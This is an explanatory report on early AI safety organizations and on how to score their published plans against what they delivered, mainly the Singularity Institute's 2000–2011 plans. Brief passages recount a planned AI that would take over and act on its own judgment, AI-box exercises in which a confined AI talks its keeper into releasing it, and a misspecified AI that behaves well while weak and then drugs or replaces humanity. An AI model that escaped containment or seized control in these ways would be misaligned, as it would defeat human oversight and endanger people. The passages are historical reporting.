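# Early AI safety organizations: what they planned and what they produced

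## The organizations, their plans and how plans are compared with results

AI safety is the study of how to keep advanced artificial intelligence (AI) from causing serious harm, including human extinction. Governments, universities and the large AI companies now pay people to work on it. Between 2000 and 2014, the field consisted of a few nonprofits and university groups that depended on a small number of donors and worried about AI systems nobody yet knew how to build. Five of the best known were the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence (renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, or MIRI, in 2013), the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge, and the Future of Life Institute. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of the permanent loss of humanity's long-term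 potential.

Several of these organizations described what they meant to do in dated public documents, which this report calls stated plans. They include fundraising appeals, grant proposals and strategic plans, such as the Singularity Institute's of 2011. Enough time has passed to compare the plans with the record. The comparison involves three questions that people often confuse: whether the organization delivered what it planned, whether the result mattered, and whether it would have happened anyway. These need separate answers because an organization can deliver everything it planned without having any effect, or drop its plan and have a large effect through something nobody planned.

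### The five organizations

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer and AI theorist, founded the Singularity Institute with Brian and Sabine Atkins in July 2000. The institute's tax forms through 2006 gave its purpose as "Create a Friendly, self-improving Artificial Intelligence", according to Timelines' wiki chronology, *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*. The institute used "Friendly AI" to mean a highly capable AI whose goals are reliably good for people, and "seed AI" to mean an AI able to redesign itself to become more intelligent. In the 2001 announcement in Foresight Institute's *Singularity Institute receives tax-exempt status*, Yudkowsky wrote that the institute was analyzing both and had begun to "evangelize" Friendly AI.

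The philosopher Nick Bostrom opened the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford in 2005, for an initial three years, with money from the futurist James Martin. The institute described its subject as "big-picture questions for human civilization". According to Timelines' *Timeline of Future of Humanity Institute*, Bostrom named three streams of work in his opening speech: human enhancement, global catastrophic risks, and better methods for studying large questions. AI had no stream of its own, though the institute later shifted its goals toward it.

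Seth Baum and Tony Barrett started the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute in the United States in 2011 to study catastrophes of every kind. In 2012 the philosopher Huw Price, the astronomer Martin Rees and the Skype developer Jaan Tallinn founded the Cambridge centre. Tallinn also co-founded the Future of Life Institute in 2014 with the physicist Max Tegmark and others.

| Organization | Founded | Founders | Early size and money | Early aim | Still running? |
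|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Singularity Institute (MIRI from 2013) | 2000 | Brian Atkins, Sabine Atkins, Eliezer Yudkowsky | About $32,000 in hand at the end of 2004; four full-time staff in early 2011 | Create a Friendly, self-improving AI | Yes |
| Future of Humanity Institute | 2005 | Nick Bostrom | Three years of initial funding; four researchers joined in 2006 | Study big-picture questions about humanity's future | No, closed 16 April 2024 |
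| Global Catastrophic Risk Institute | 2011 | Seth Baum, Tony Barrett | Two founders, outside any university | Find ways to reduce the risk of global catastrophe | Yes, as of 2025 |
| Centre for the Study of Existential Risk | 2012 | Huw Price, Martin Rees, Jaan Tallinn | Three founders, inside Cambridge University | Study and reduce risks of human extinction | Yes, as of 2025 |
| Future of Life Institute | 2014 | Max Tegmark, Jaan Tallinn, Meia Chita-Tegmark, Anthony Aguirre, Viktoriya Krakovna | Volunteers at first | Reduce existential risks, above all from AI | Yes |

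The early organizations had little money. *SIAI—An Examination* (2011), an outsider's review of the Singularity Institute's tax filings, traces the first real growth to a few large donors, three of whom gave $323,000 between them in 2007. Notes taken by the charity evaluator GiveWell in February 2011 list four full-time salaries totaling $226,000. The surviving organizations have since grown a great deal. According to filings on ProPublica, MIRI spent $6.51 million in 2024 (*Machine Intelligence Research Institute Inc*) and the Future of Life Institute spent $17.4 million (*Future Of Life Institute*). A missed goal in the early plans may reflect a lack of money as much as a bad idea.

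Several of the five organizations also shared people and funding, which makes it hard to divide the credit for anything they achieved. Tallinn co-founded two of them, and in the winter of 2010–11 he and another donor, Edwin Evans, offered to match up to $125,000 in gifts to the Singularity Institute. Bostrom advised MIRI on research.

### From inputs to impact

Evaluators use a chain that runs from inputs to outputs, outcomes and impact. In a vaccination campaign, the inputs are money, nurses and vaccine, and the outputs are what the campaign itself produces, the injections. The outcome is immunity among the people who came, and the impact, or final aim, is fewer deaths from the disease.

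The campaign's managers control the injections fairly directly but have much less control over the deaths, which also depend on sanitation, hospitals and the disease itself. Mayne (2008), in *Contribution Analysis*, describes this as a move from direct control to direct influence to indirect influence. Mayne also uses vaccination to show when counting outputs is nearly enough. Earlier programs have established that vaccines produce immunity, so an evaluator who confirms the injections can assume that immunity followed.

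For an AI safety organization, the inputs are donations and researchers' time. An output might be a paper, a conference, a website or a new organization. An outcome is a change in other people's beliefs, work or decisions that results from the output, such as a computer scientist taking up the problem after reading a paper. The impact is a lower risk from advanced AI. The vaccination shortcut doesn't work here, because no earlier program has established that papers about AI risk reduce that risk. The impact also can't be observed directly, because it is a drop in the probability of a catastrophe. Direct evidence about these five organizations can therefore show outcomes at most, and any claim about their impact has to rest on argument.

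Much early AI safety work was field-building, which was meant to bring people, money and legitimacy to a research area rather than to solve its problems directly. This adds a step between an organization's work and the research that results. A conference may persuade a physicist, who then founds an institute whose grants pay for a paper. At each step, the evaluator is judging something the conference's organizers had less control over.

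### Three methods of evaluation

In the late 1960s Malcolm Provus led a project to evaluate programs in the Pittsburgh public schools, when schools often introduced federally funded programs without adequate planning. In *The Discrepancy Evaluation Model*, Provus (1969) defined evaluation as the comparison of performance against a standard. The discrepancy is the difference between the two, so an evaluator's first job is to obtain a standard.

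Provus set out five comparisons for evaluating a program. The evaluator first checks the program's design against criteria for a sound design, then checks its operation, interim results and final results, in that order, against that design. The fifth comparison is between the program's cost and that of other programs with the same product. After each of the first four comparisons, managers can continue to the next stage, repeat the stage after changing the program or the standard, return to the first stage, or end the program.

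Provus found that a school program usually had at least three designs at once: the funding proposal, the administrators' version, and the version held by the people doing the work. Pittsburgh's evaluators called the staff together and wrote a new baseline. Nobody can do that for a small AI nonprofit's plans from 2000 or 2011, so an outsider has to rely on what the organization published, which is closest to the funding proposal and is at least the version donors saw. Provus also considered it normal for a new program to change its goals, because staff learn what is possible as they go. An evaluator needs dates to tell that kind of revision from one made after the goal had failed.

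Discrepancy evaluation works well for checking whether an organization delivered what it planned, but it misses results that were not in the plan. For example, a checklist of research goals would not include *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*, a long work of fan fiction that Yudkowsky began publishing in February 2010. According to Timelines, several of MIRI's larger donors first encountered the organization through it.

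In 1972 the evaluation theorist Michael Scriven proposed evaluating programs without reference to their goals. Youker (2024), in *Scriven's Goal-Free Evaluation*, traces the idea to the product testers of *Consumer Reports* magazine, who test a toaster against their own criteria rather than the manufacturer's goals and report the results. A goal-free evaluator of a program likewise looks for what happened, asks whether the program can plausibly account for it, and judges how far each effect was good, bad or neutral. In Scriven's strict version the evaluator must not know the goals at all. That version cannot be applied to the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, because its name indicates its goal. Youker also describes a usable, looser variant, "goal-dismissive" evaluation, in which the evaluator may know the goals but gives them no special weight.

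Goal-free evaluation is also the only method that works when no one has written the goals down. Youker's example is an anonymous gift that made college free for graduates of the public schools in Kalamazoo, Michigan. The donors refused to state their aims, so every evaluation of the gift is goal-free by default. The Future of Humanity Institute comes close to this between 2011 and 2015. According to Timelines, it seems to have published no annual or achievement report in those years, although Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* came out then.

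A goal-free evaluator would miss broken promises. In July 2001 the Singularity Institute launched Flare, a programming language meant to help build a superhuman AI, and in 2003 it cancelled the project. A search for effects would probably turn up nothing about Flare, though a donor from 2001 might reasonably want to know about it. It is also hard to judge whether effects are good or bad. Publicity about the dangers of powerful AI, for example, may draw people into making AI safe as well as into making it powerful.

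John Mayne's contribution analysis deals with cause. In medicine an evaluator would compare the treated patients with a control group. History offers no second world in which the Singularity Institute never existed, so the counterfactual, meaning what would have happened without the organization or the grant, stays out of view. Mayne's substitute is to build a causal story and try to break it, in six steps:

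1. State the cause-and-effect question, and how much confidence the answer needs.
2. Write out the theory of change: each expected result in order, with the assumption behind every link and the risks to it.
3. Gather the existing evidence on the results, the assumptions and other influences.
4. Assemble the story and find its weak links.
5. Look for new evidence on those links.
6. Revise the story, and go round again if necessary.

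According to Mayne, an evaluator can infer that a program contributed to the results when the theory is plausible, the program carried out its activities, the expected chain of results occurred, and the evaluator has accounted for other influences.

The last condition matters most, as one case shows. From 2006 to 2012 the Singularity Institute ran the Singularity Summit, an annual public conference on future technology. Timelines quotes a claim that the Summit played "a key causal role in getting Max Tegmark interested and the FLI created" (FLI is the Future of Life Institute). The Summits did take place, and the institute opened in 2014. But Tegmark and Bostrom had already published a paper on the likelihood of a doomsday catastrophe in December 2005, five months before the first Summit, so Tegmark's interest in catastrophe had another source. The Summit may still have turned that interest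 toward AI, and an evaluator at step five would look for Tegmark's own account.

The method does not measure how much each cause contributed. In a later brief, which BetterEvaluation summarizes, Mayne argued that a program can make a difference as one necessary part of a set of causes that are sufficient only together. This seems right for a field where five organizations shared donors and advisers. Each could then truthfully claim to have been necessary for the same result, and a funder could not use the method to calculate how much a given grant achieved. Working backward from a known success is also risky, because almost any earlier event can be made to fit the story.

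The methods address different questions, so an evaluator can use them together. Provus's comparison can be used to check what the organization delivered, a goal-free search to find outputs and effects outside the plan, and Mayne's steps to assess whether any of it mattered or would have happened anyway.

### Scoring a plan

To apply Provus's comparison to a published plan, the scorer splits the plan into separate goals and gives each one of four marks.

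- Delivered: by the scoring date the thing exists, and it meets any number or standard in the plan.
- Partly delivered: an identifiable part of it exists, or all of it exists but falls short of the number or standard.
- Not delivered: the public record shows no such thing, or shows only preparatory work.
- Too vague to score: no record that anyone could imagine would count as failure.

The completion rate is the share of the goals that the organization delivered by a given date, with half credit for partial delivery. If D, P and N are the numbers of goals delivered, partly delivered and not delivered, then

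Completion rate = (D + ½P) ÷ (D + P + N)

The scorer leaves vague goals out of both the numerator and the denominator, and reports the number of them alongside the rate. If some goals matter more than others, the scorer gives each goal a weight, multiplies that weight by 1, ½ or 0 according to the goal's mark, and divides the total by the sum of the weights.

The table describes an imaginary organization with five goals for its first year. The last two columns show the weights that two readers might give those goals, one who cares most about research and one who cares most about outreach.

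| Goal | End of year one | End of year two | Research weights | Outreach weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hold a public conference | Delivered | Delivered | 1 | 5 |
| Publish six papers | Partly delivered (three) | Delivered | 3 | 3 |
| Hire a research director | Not delivered | Delivered | 1 | 1 |
| Finish a technical book | Not delivered | Not delivered | 5 | 1 |
| Raise awareness of AI risk | Too vague | Too vague | – | – |

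With equal weights, the rate is 1.5 out of 4 (37.5%) at the deadline and 3 out of 4 (75%) a year later. The research weights give 25% and then 50%, and the outreach weights give 65% and then 90%. The same accurately reported record can therefore yield six different rates, from 25% to 90%. Counting the vague goal as a success would raise the equal-weight rates to 50% and 80%.

Equal weights are crude but are the safer default, because a scorer who picks weights after seeing the results can hardly avoid favoring one side. A rate also means little unless the scoring date is given. A score at the plan's own deadline tests the promise as the organization made it. A later score is more lenient but also informative, because people commonly underestimate how long their projects will take.

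MIRI's 2025 fundraiser is a real example of how the scoring date can change the result. The organization set out to raise $6 million by 31 December 2025. MIRI's *Announcing major new donations, and recapping the 2025 fundraiser* (2026) reports a total of $3.4 million by that date, including matching funds, or 57% of the target. In January a donor offered $2.9 million to complete the goal. A scorer would mark the goal partly delivered on 31 December and delivered a few weeks later. MIRI also revised its count of direct gifts at the deadline from just over $1.6 million to $1.8 million after staff reconciled checks, pledges and employer matches.

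### What can distort the comparison

Some goals are too vague to be scored as failures. In 2010 the Singularity Institute added to the mission on its tax forms the aim to "otherwise improve the probability of humanity surviving future technological advances". Nothing short of human extinction could count against that aim, so nobody could ever score it as a failure. The institute's original purpose, to create a Friendly AI, was specific enough to fail clearly. Strict scoring is hardest on organizations that set specific goals, and this report therefore gives the number of vague goals beside every rate.

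Much of the surviving evidence consists of organizations' own published judgments of how well they met their goals. MIRI (2025) describes its main focus from 2000 to about 2022 as technical research, but it ran a public conference every year from 2006 to 2012 and announced in April 2013 that it would put less effort into outreach and more into mathematics. The discrepancy need not reflect dishonesty, since organizations tend to simplify their history as they retell it. Outside reviews can also rely on an organization's own account. *SIAI—An Examination* was written by someone with no affiliation with the institute, but it copied part of its list of the institute's achievements from the institute's own text and ended with the writer resolving to donate more. It also asked how donors would verify the value of the institute's core research in coming years.

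Organizations also replace their plans, sometimes without drawing attention to it. The mission on the Singularity Institute's tax forms changed in 2007, 2010 and 2013. Building a smarter-than-human intelligence had once been the whole mission, but by 2013 it was the last of four items, after research, awareness and advice, and was qualified with "as necessary". Yudkowsky published "The Plan to Singularity" in January 2000 and was more open about changing it, labelling large parts "obsolete" on 1 September that year and giving the reasons. The practical remedy is to score the version that was public when the work began and to note any later one separately.

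These organizations published mostly on the web, where pages can disappear. The Singularity Institute moved from singinst.org to singularity.org in mid-2012 and to intelligence.org in early 2013. By August 2013 a different organization, Singularity University, was running singularity.org, so an old link to one of the institute's plans could lead to the wrong organization's site. The Future of Humanity Institute now directs visitors to the Internet Archive for copies of its official website. The archive copies a page only on particular days, so it may have no copy of a plan that was online briefly.

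Gaps in the evidence can also mislead in either direction. *SIAI—An Examination* had no financial data for 2000 or 2001, but MIRI's *Transparency and Financials* later listed a tax filing for every year from 2000 to 2022, so the filings existed and the search had missed them. Other gaps are permanent, because anyone who tried to make AI safe in those years, failed, and left no papers or website will not appear in any comparison. The five organizations here are remembered probably in part because something they did worked, so an average over them is likely to make small AI safety organizations as a class look more successful than they were.

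## The Singularity Institute's plan to build a self-improving AI, 2000 to 2010

Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote the Singularity Institute's first plan before the institute existed, and posted it to several mailing lists on 1 January 2000. *The Plan to Singularity* (Yudkowsky, 2000) defined the Singularity as the technological creation of smarter-than-human intelligence and described how to bring it about, which Yudkowsky said he intended to spend his life doing.

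### The steps and the dates

Yudkowsky believed that a mind was too complex for any single project with realistic funding to write. He therefore wanted to draw much of the software industry into the work, in roughly this order:

1. Flare, a new programming language. Flare would store programs and data as XML, a text format that is easy to extend and annotate. The AI did not strictly need it at first, but it was the easiest project to explain and to hand to someone else, and an early success would attract volunteers.
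2. Aicore, an open-source AI architecture, with code that anyone could use and improve. A programmer would add a module for one subject, such as cash flow, and Aicore would supply general abilities such as planning and prediction.
3. An AI industry. The first products would help programmers write and debug software. Companies would adopt them to save money, and some would improve them.
4. A self-optimizing compiler. A compiler translates a program into instructions that a computer can run. An AI that understood both forms could rewrite any program to run faster, including its own.
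5. A seed AI. Programmers would give the best version of Aicore the ability to redesign itself, and run it on rented supercomputers if necessary, until it exceeded human intelligence.

The AI would then take over. Yudkowsky expected it to develop molecular nanotechnology (machines that build things atom by atom) within a couple of weeks, perhaps using a small laboratory in the institute's basement, and then to disable the world's nuclear weapons.

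Yudkowsky set a target date of 2010 for the AI, and preferred 2005, because he feared that people would develop nanotechnology first, which he expected to lead quickly to a war that might kill everyone. To find his deadline, he estimated when each technology would arrive if nobody intervened. He gave nanotechnology an even chance of arriving by 2010, and put AI at 2020 and uploading, the copying of a human mind into a computer, at 2040. He thought that investment could speed up AI enough to overcome the gap of about ten years and arrive before nanotechnology, but that uploading was too far behind.

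Yudkowsky judged an action by how far it shifted the probabilities of good and bad futures. In principle, this means multiplying the probability of each future by its value and adding the results. In his example, one action leads to a 30% chance of nanotechnological war and a 50% chance of a Singularity, and another leads to chances of 20% and 45%. If a Singularity is worth 1 and a war −1, the first action scores 0.20 and the second 0.25, so the second is better even though it makes a Singularity less likely. Yudkowsky never did this arithmetic for his own plan, and relied instead on rules of thumb that he drew from the method.

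The estimates were guesses. For nanotechnology, he started from a 1995 magazine report that the engineer Eric Drexler expected it in 2015, then moved the date forward because of recent breakthroughs and investments. He put off explaining how he derived his figures. His preferred date also conflicted with his schedule. He hoped to release a first version of Flare within a year and to have Aicore doing something impressive in two or three years, but he did not expect many users for at least four. He admitted that this made 2005 "a touch unrealistic", and it left six years for everything else. He thought the work could start with about $100,000, but wanted $300,000 available to sustain it for three years. The final stages might cost $100 million to $1 billion or more.

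### A new plan within months

Yudkowsky marked large parts of the plan obsolete five weeks after the institute was founded on 27 July 2000. He now planned for a small private team to write the seed AI in three stages, without open-source development and perhaps without an AI industry. He kept the old strategy in case seed AI proved harder than he expected.

The following January, in *Re: What's in store for 2008?*, Yudkowsky (2001) explained the change to Samantha Atkins, a skeptical correspondent. He argued that because brain cells fire only about 200 times a second, the brain needs an enormous number of them working at once to do what a fast computer can do one step at a time. This cut his estimate of the computing power needed by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000, and he now thought he could build the AI himself on a cluster of ordinary computers. Atkins asked for evidence, a development plan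 and a staffing plan. Yudkowsky replied that he thought he knew how to do it but had not yet written it down. Another message in the thread discussed his new date of 2008, with a range extending to 2020.

He also gave Atkins a new sequence of steps. The institute would obtain tax-exempt status, produce a design detailed enough for engineers to work from, find money and engineers, and start work. This sequence is a fairer standard for judging the following years than the 2000 plan, because it was current when the institute began to accept donations. The institute never completed the sequence, though it did obtain tax-exempt status in April 2001, when Yudkowsky (2001) invited supporters to donate in *SingInst receives tax-exempt status!*

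### Flare, the missing programmers and OpenCog

The institute launched the Flare programming language project in July 2001 under the programmer Dmitriy Myshkin. KurzweilAI's *XML-based 'Flare' programming language project launched* (2001) quotes Yudkowsky as saying that the institute was developing Flare because existing tools were inadequate and Flare would let an AI examine and change its own code. The project's home page listed five team members, including Yudkowsky, and described the design as "proposed".

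Flare was no longer meant to lead to a larger industry, and it was only loosely connected to the AI. Two weeks after the launch, Yudkowsky wrote in *Milestones for GISAI* (2001) that the milestones for seed AI had "nothing to do with Flare", though he still considered the language necessary. The first milestones were to make the AI's parts work separately and then produce one thought together, with the programmers arranging every step in advance. The Flare Project thought a production-quality version of Flare would probably not exist when the institute began writing the AI.

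The institute cancelled Flare in 2003. According to a copied encyclopedia entry, *Singularity Institute* (2011), it did so to concentrate more on Friendly AI. Money had also become scarce. In November 2002, Brian Atkins announced that he and Sabine Atkins could no longer support the institute financially, but wrote that this should not affect its plans. Yudkowsky (2002) replied to the announcement in *Finding new support for SIAI Research Fellowship*.

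The programming team never formed. According to Timelines, Yudkowsky told SL4, a mailing list about superintelligent AI and related subjects, in April 2003 that the Singularity Institute needed an executive director and "extremely bright programmers". Tyler Emerson became executive director in March 2004. The institute's newsletter, *The SIAI Voice* (2004), still carried an "AI Project Update" that May.

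Losing Brian and Sabine Atkins's support may help explain why the institute formed no team at first, but lack of money is a weaker explanation for later years. By February 2006 the investor Peter Thiel had matched $100,000 in donations, and larger gifts followed in 2007. Timelines still records no team hired to write the seed AI. The institute spent its money on other things, which suggests that its priorities had changed along with its finances.

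The Singularity Institute returned to AI development in 2007, with a different approach, when it made Ben Goertzel its director of research. Goertzel, an AI researcher, already ran Novamente, a company trying to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with abilities as broad as a person's. The institute's *February 2008 Update* (2008) announced OpenCog, an open-source framework for researchers and programmers to build and share AI programs. OpenCog resembled Aicore, the shared architecture Yudkowsky had planned in 2000 and dropped the same year.

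The institute gave OpenCog a grant, and Novamente donated software that it had developed since 2001. Eleven interns worked on OpenCog in the summer of 2008, funded by Google's Summer of Code. Emerson left early in 2009 and Michael Vassar became president. The institute then gave OpenCog less attention. Goertzel stepped down as research director in 2010, and the project continued without the institute. OpenCog counts as an output of the institute because the institute helped to start it, but the institute did not build it, and it was not part of either of Yudkowsky's early plans.

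### How the mission changed

The mission on the institute's tax forms, as Timelines transcribes it, became steadily less committed to building an AI.

| Years | Aim for building AI | Other aims |
|---|---|---|
| 2000–2006 | "Create a Friendly, self-improving Artificial Intelligence" | None |
| 2007–2009 | Develop "safe, stable and self-modifying" AGI | Support research and foster a research community |
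| 2010–2012 | Develop the "theory and particulars" of safe self-improving AI | Support research, foster a research community and improve humanity's chances of survival |
| 2013–2015 | Implement a smarter-than-human intelligence "as necessary" | Do research, raise awareness and give advice |

The forms do not fully reflect what the staff were doing. The institute added a research community to its mission in 2007, shortly before it put more into AI software than it had since Flare. A clearer change came in 2010, when Goertzel left the research post and the institute's aim became to develop a theory.

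Other documents fit this change. The Singularity Institute's *Research Areas* (2011) divides the work into two phases and leaves most AI design and engineering to the second. The first phase consists mainly of mathematical theory, software tools and tests for intelligence and ethical behavior. In an overview from 2010 or later, the institute described itself as "dedicated to researching artificial intelligence risks" and listed publications first among its key achievements.

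### Yudkowsky's change of mind

In 2000 Yudkowsky expected nanotechnology to threaten catastrophe and AI to prevent it. He worried less about the AI's aims than about the institute's board, which he thought might lose its nerve at the last moment or demand "unworkable Asimov Laws", a reference to the rules for robots in Isaac Asimov's fiction. He wrote that humanity was in no position to be picky "about what kind of Singularity we get". He planned some safeguards, including a goal system with most of the precautions that a real AI would need. But he also intended the AI to decide for itself what to do next once it was intelligent enough, which is reasonable only if a very intelligent AI can be expected to have good aims.

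Timelines places Yudkowsky's change of mind between 2000 and 2003, when he realized that a superintelligence would not necessarily follow human morality. His work from those years shows the change in progress. In June 2001, his *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (Yudkowsky, 2001) treated benevolence as something that designers would have to produce, and analyzed how an AI's psychology might differ from a human's. In 2002 he twice played the part of an AI confined to a computer, and both times he talked another person into releasing it. The exercise makes sense only if a superintelligent AI might be dangerous to release.

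By May 2003 Yudkowsky was describing how a well-meant goal could end in disaster. Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist, had proposed training an AI to value human happiness as it appears in people's faces, voices and body language. Hibbard (2003), in *Re: SIAI's flawed friendliness analysis*, quotes Yudkowsky's objection that an AI with that goal could drug everyone, or replace humanity with vast numbers of microscopic mannequins that displayed the right expressions. The AI would seem to work while it was too weak to do either, so good behavior in a weak AI would be no evidence of how a strong one would behave. Hibbard rejected the criticism, but it shows how far Yudkowsky had moved from the plan of 2000.

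Yudkowsky's later account is consistent with these documents. In a passage that readers quote under his essay *The Magnitude of His Own Folly*, he recalls realizing that he had failed to revise his beliefs for six years, and that he had to stop and admit, "I don't know how to do this yet."

### Failure or learning?

The institute did not produce the seed AI, the open-source architecture or the AI industry envisioned in its 2000 plan, and it did not finish Flare. The main part of the plan it carried out was establishing itself as a tax-exempt charity that could accept donations.

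The reasons for abandoning the plan differed from one decision to the next. Yudkowsky dropped the open-source strategy in September 2000, before the institute had started work on it, so he was not covering up a failure. He had concluded that building the AI would be easier than he had thought, but nothing in the next ten years supported that conclusion, and the sequence he replaced the strategy with failed. It is harder to say why the institute dropped Flare, because money ran short at about the same time as its priorities changed.

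The change of mind about morality looks more like learning, because it changed what would have counted as success. If Yudkowsky's later view is correct, carrying out the 2000 plan might have caused the kind of catastrophe the institute was trying to prevent. But stopping probably saved money and years of work rather than averting a disaster, because five people designing a programming language were nowhere near building a superintelligence. Yudkowsky had hoped to build the AI before nanotechnology arrived, but nanotechnology had not arrived by 2010 either, so missing the deadline did not have the consequence he feared.

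### What the institute produced instead

Some of the institute's papers were steps toward the AI it never built. *Creating Friendly AI* dealt with the AI's goals. *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence* (Yudkowsky, 2002) dealt with its intelligence, which it divided into five levels: code, sensory modalities, concepts, thoughts and deliberation. These two papers were the closest the institute came to the design Yudkowsky had promised in January 2001, but they set out theory, and by then he had wanted something engineers could start to build.

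In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004), Yudkowsky proposed that a superintelligence's highest goal should come from what people would collectively want if they knew more and thought more clearly. The paper did not settle how to compute this. In *Research Areas*, the Singularity Institute acknowledged that Yudkowsky had presented the idea only informally, and that a population whose members held sufficiently different beliefs might have no coherent volition.

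Yudkowsky's 2000 plan contained a faint precedent for the Singularity Summit: it listed "hold conventions" among the things the institute could do once it had around $10 million. The institute had far less than that when the first Summit took place at Stanford in May 2006. The blog Fight Aging! printed a correction from Emerson in *The Singularity Summit at Stanford, May 13th*, saying that this was a Stanford event, organized by the university's Symbolic Systems Program and co-sponsored by the institute and a student transhumanist group. The Summits later had influence well beyond the people who attended.

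The institute's best-known writing also began as a way to recruit people to build the AI. In the April 2003 message asking for programmers, Yudkowsky said he hoped to attract them by writing a book on the theory and practice of rationality. In 2000 he had mentioned rationality training only as a minor project, in case nanotechnology came first.

The economist Robin Hanson started the blog *Overcoming Bias* in November 2006, and Yudkowsky published a long series of essays there on reasoning, science and AI that became known as the Sequences. In February 2009 he used them as the starting material for LessWrong, a website where readers could write and discuss their own posts, and he completed the Sequences that April. The edited collection of these essays, *Rationality: A-Z*, now serves as an introduction to the ideas behind LessWrong, MIRI and much of the effective altruism movement, which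 tries to find the most effective ways to do good.

The Sequences were therefore partly planned. Yudkowsky had announced their subject and intended readers more than three years before the blog began, but he had announced them for a book meant to find programmers for a seed AI. LessWrong counts as unplanned, because no surviving plan from before 2009 mentions a public discussion site. In 2000 Yudkowsky had written that "community solidification" did not require an institute, because free mailing lists could do it.

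The recruiting worked, though for different jobs. In its list of accomplishments for 2009, quoted by Timelines, the institute called LessWrong "a key venue for SIAI recruitment", and many participants in its new Visiting Fellows Program had discovered it there. The book took longer, and Yudkowsky was writing two books on rationality when GiveWell interviewed the institute's staff in February 2011. In 2015, twelve years after Yudkowsky's message to the mailing list, MIRI published the collected posts as *Rationality: From AI to Zombies*, which Miller reviewed in *Rifts in Rationality*.

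## The Singularity Institute's 2010 project list and 2011 strategic plan

By the end of 2009, the Singularity Institute was putting much of its effort into papers, visiting researchers, LessWrong and the Summit. Its plans had become small enough to check item by item. It offered donors a list of projects for 2010, and in August 2011 it published a strategic plan with 20 numbered goals. People at the institute later described frankly how both had gone.

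### The 2010 Singularity Research Challenge

The institute opened a fundraiser called the 2010 Singularity Research Challenge on 23 December 2009. Five donors promised to match up to $100,000 in gifts until the end of February, so a full match would bring in $200,000. According to MIRI's *Announcing the 2010 Singularity Research Challenge* (2009), a donor could direct a gift to one of several grant proposals. Once gifts covered a proposal's full amount, the institute was "publicly committed" to funding it. Some proposals that fell short would still go ahead on general funds, but many would not.

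Each proposal had a budget. *SIAI Matching Challenge* (2009), a blog post inviting readers to pick a project, reproduces the budget for a paper on anthropics, the study of how to reason from one's own existence as an observer. The institute normally estimated 1.25 months of one person's work for a conference paper. It multiplied this by 1.5 because the topic was broad, which gave about 1.9 months. At $2,400 a month for a skilled researcher, the work would cost $4,560, and conference fees and travel brought the total to $5,960.

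MIRI's *2010 Singularity Research Challenge Fulfilled!* (2010) confirms that the institute reached its target on the last day. Few donors wanted to choose a project, though, and the final tally in *The Last Days of the Singularity Challenge*, a LessWrong thread, shows that $78,455 of the $100,000 went to the general fund. One reader gave $500 to a "Hard Takeoff Paper", about the possibility of AI improving very suddenly. Another considered earmarking a gift but decided that the institute could better judge where to put the money.

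Carl Shulman, a researcher at the institute, later said that only two papers had received specific funding through the Challenge. On a strict reading, the institute had promised donors little more than those two papers. The full list is still a fair standard because it shows what the institute thought it could do with the money.

In June 2011, a LessWrong reader asked what had happened to the papers, and Shulman answered project by project. The table applies the scoring rule set out earlier and counts a written but unpublished paper as partly delivered. It leaves out the anthropics and hard takeoff papers, whose later history is unclear.

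| Project | Status in June 2011 | Mark in June 2011 | Mark in April 2013 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singularity FAQ | A version online | Delivered | Delivered |
| Grants for visitors | Spent | Delivered | Delivered |
| Paper on the coherence of human goals | Presented at the AGI-10 conference | Delivered | Delivered |
| Paper on software minds and economic growth | Presented at the ECAP-2010 conference; no journal article yet | Partly | At least partly |
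| Paper on containing a superintelligence | Accepted by a conference that the organizers then cancelled; a related book chapter in progress | Partly | At least partly |
| Paper on brain emulation and AGI | Late; submitted to a journal | Partly | At least partly |
| Paper on collective action problems | Submitted as a book chapter | Partly | At least partly |
| Two papers for the journal *Minds and Machines* | In limbo after the journal cancelled a special issue | Partly (both) | At least partly (both) |
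| Introductory web pages | One online, for academics | Partly | Delivered |
| Paper on philanthropy and AI risk | Outside author never delivered; a second author still writing | Not delivered | Unclear |
| System for reporting progress | "Failed badly" | Not delivered | Partly |

Three of the 12 projects were complete in June 2011, seven were partly complete and two had failed, for a completion rate of 54%. All 12 were specific enough to score.

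Shulman blamed much of this on the planning fallacy, the common tendency to underestimate how long a project will take. He thought the institute had been too optimistic about how easily skilled people would make progress through its Visiting Fellows Program and by other means. The budgets support his explanation. They allowed 1.25 to 1.9 months per paper, and at that rate one full-time researcher could have written all eight in 10 to 15 months. Two of the eight had become conference papers fifteen months after the fundraiser closed.

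The estimates covered thinking, writing and travel, but not the problems that held up half of the papers, such as a cancelled conference or an author who never delivered. The institute could hardly have predicted any particular problem, but anyone planning eight papers should expect a few. Lack of money seems to have mattered less. The paper on software minds reached a conference without any donations earmarked for it. In early 2011 the fellows program cost about $15,000 a month, as much as two and a half papers at the institute's own price.

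The failure to report was arguably worse for donors than the delays, because someone who had paid for a particular paper had no regular way to follow its progress. Shulman gave his account only because a reader asked for it. He also pointed out that staff had written papers outside the Challenge that a check of the list alone would miss, including one by Bostrom and Yudkowsky on the ethics of AI.

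The record improved over the extra two years to April 2013, but the size of the improvement depends on the six unfinished or unpublished papers, whose outcome is uncertain. If none of them progressed any further, the rate in April 2013 was 63%. It would rise to 96% if all six found publishers and the second author finished the paper on philanthropy. Timelines dates the publication of *Singularity Hypotheses*, the book for which Shulman's colleagues had been writing chapters, to that month. The book contained chapters by researchers at the institute, but the chapters from the 2010 list may not be among them. The institute had also published more introductory pages and was sending donors a monthly newsletter, though this was not a system for tracking individual projects.

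### The 2011 strategic plan

The institute released its next plan on 26 August 2011 as part of an effort to become more transparent, according to MIRI's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute Strategic Plan 2011* (2011). The Singularity Institute's *Strategic Plan* (2011) groups its goals under three strategies, with four goals on Friendly AI research, nine on outreach and fundraising, and seven on running the organization. Nine of the goals have lettered subgoals, 35 in all.

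The plan also set out what the institute would do at two levels of funding. With no increase, the institute would expand the Summit and the volunteer program, redesign its website and invite four to eight more research associates. Yudkowsky would also finish his books on rationality and return to research. With another $500,000 a year, the institute would hire two full-time researchers, run a summer program for young mathematicians and offer prizes for solving problems.

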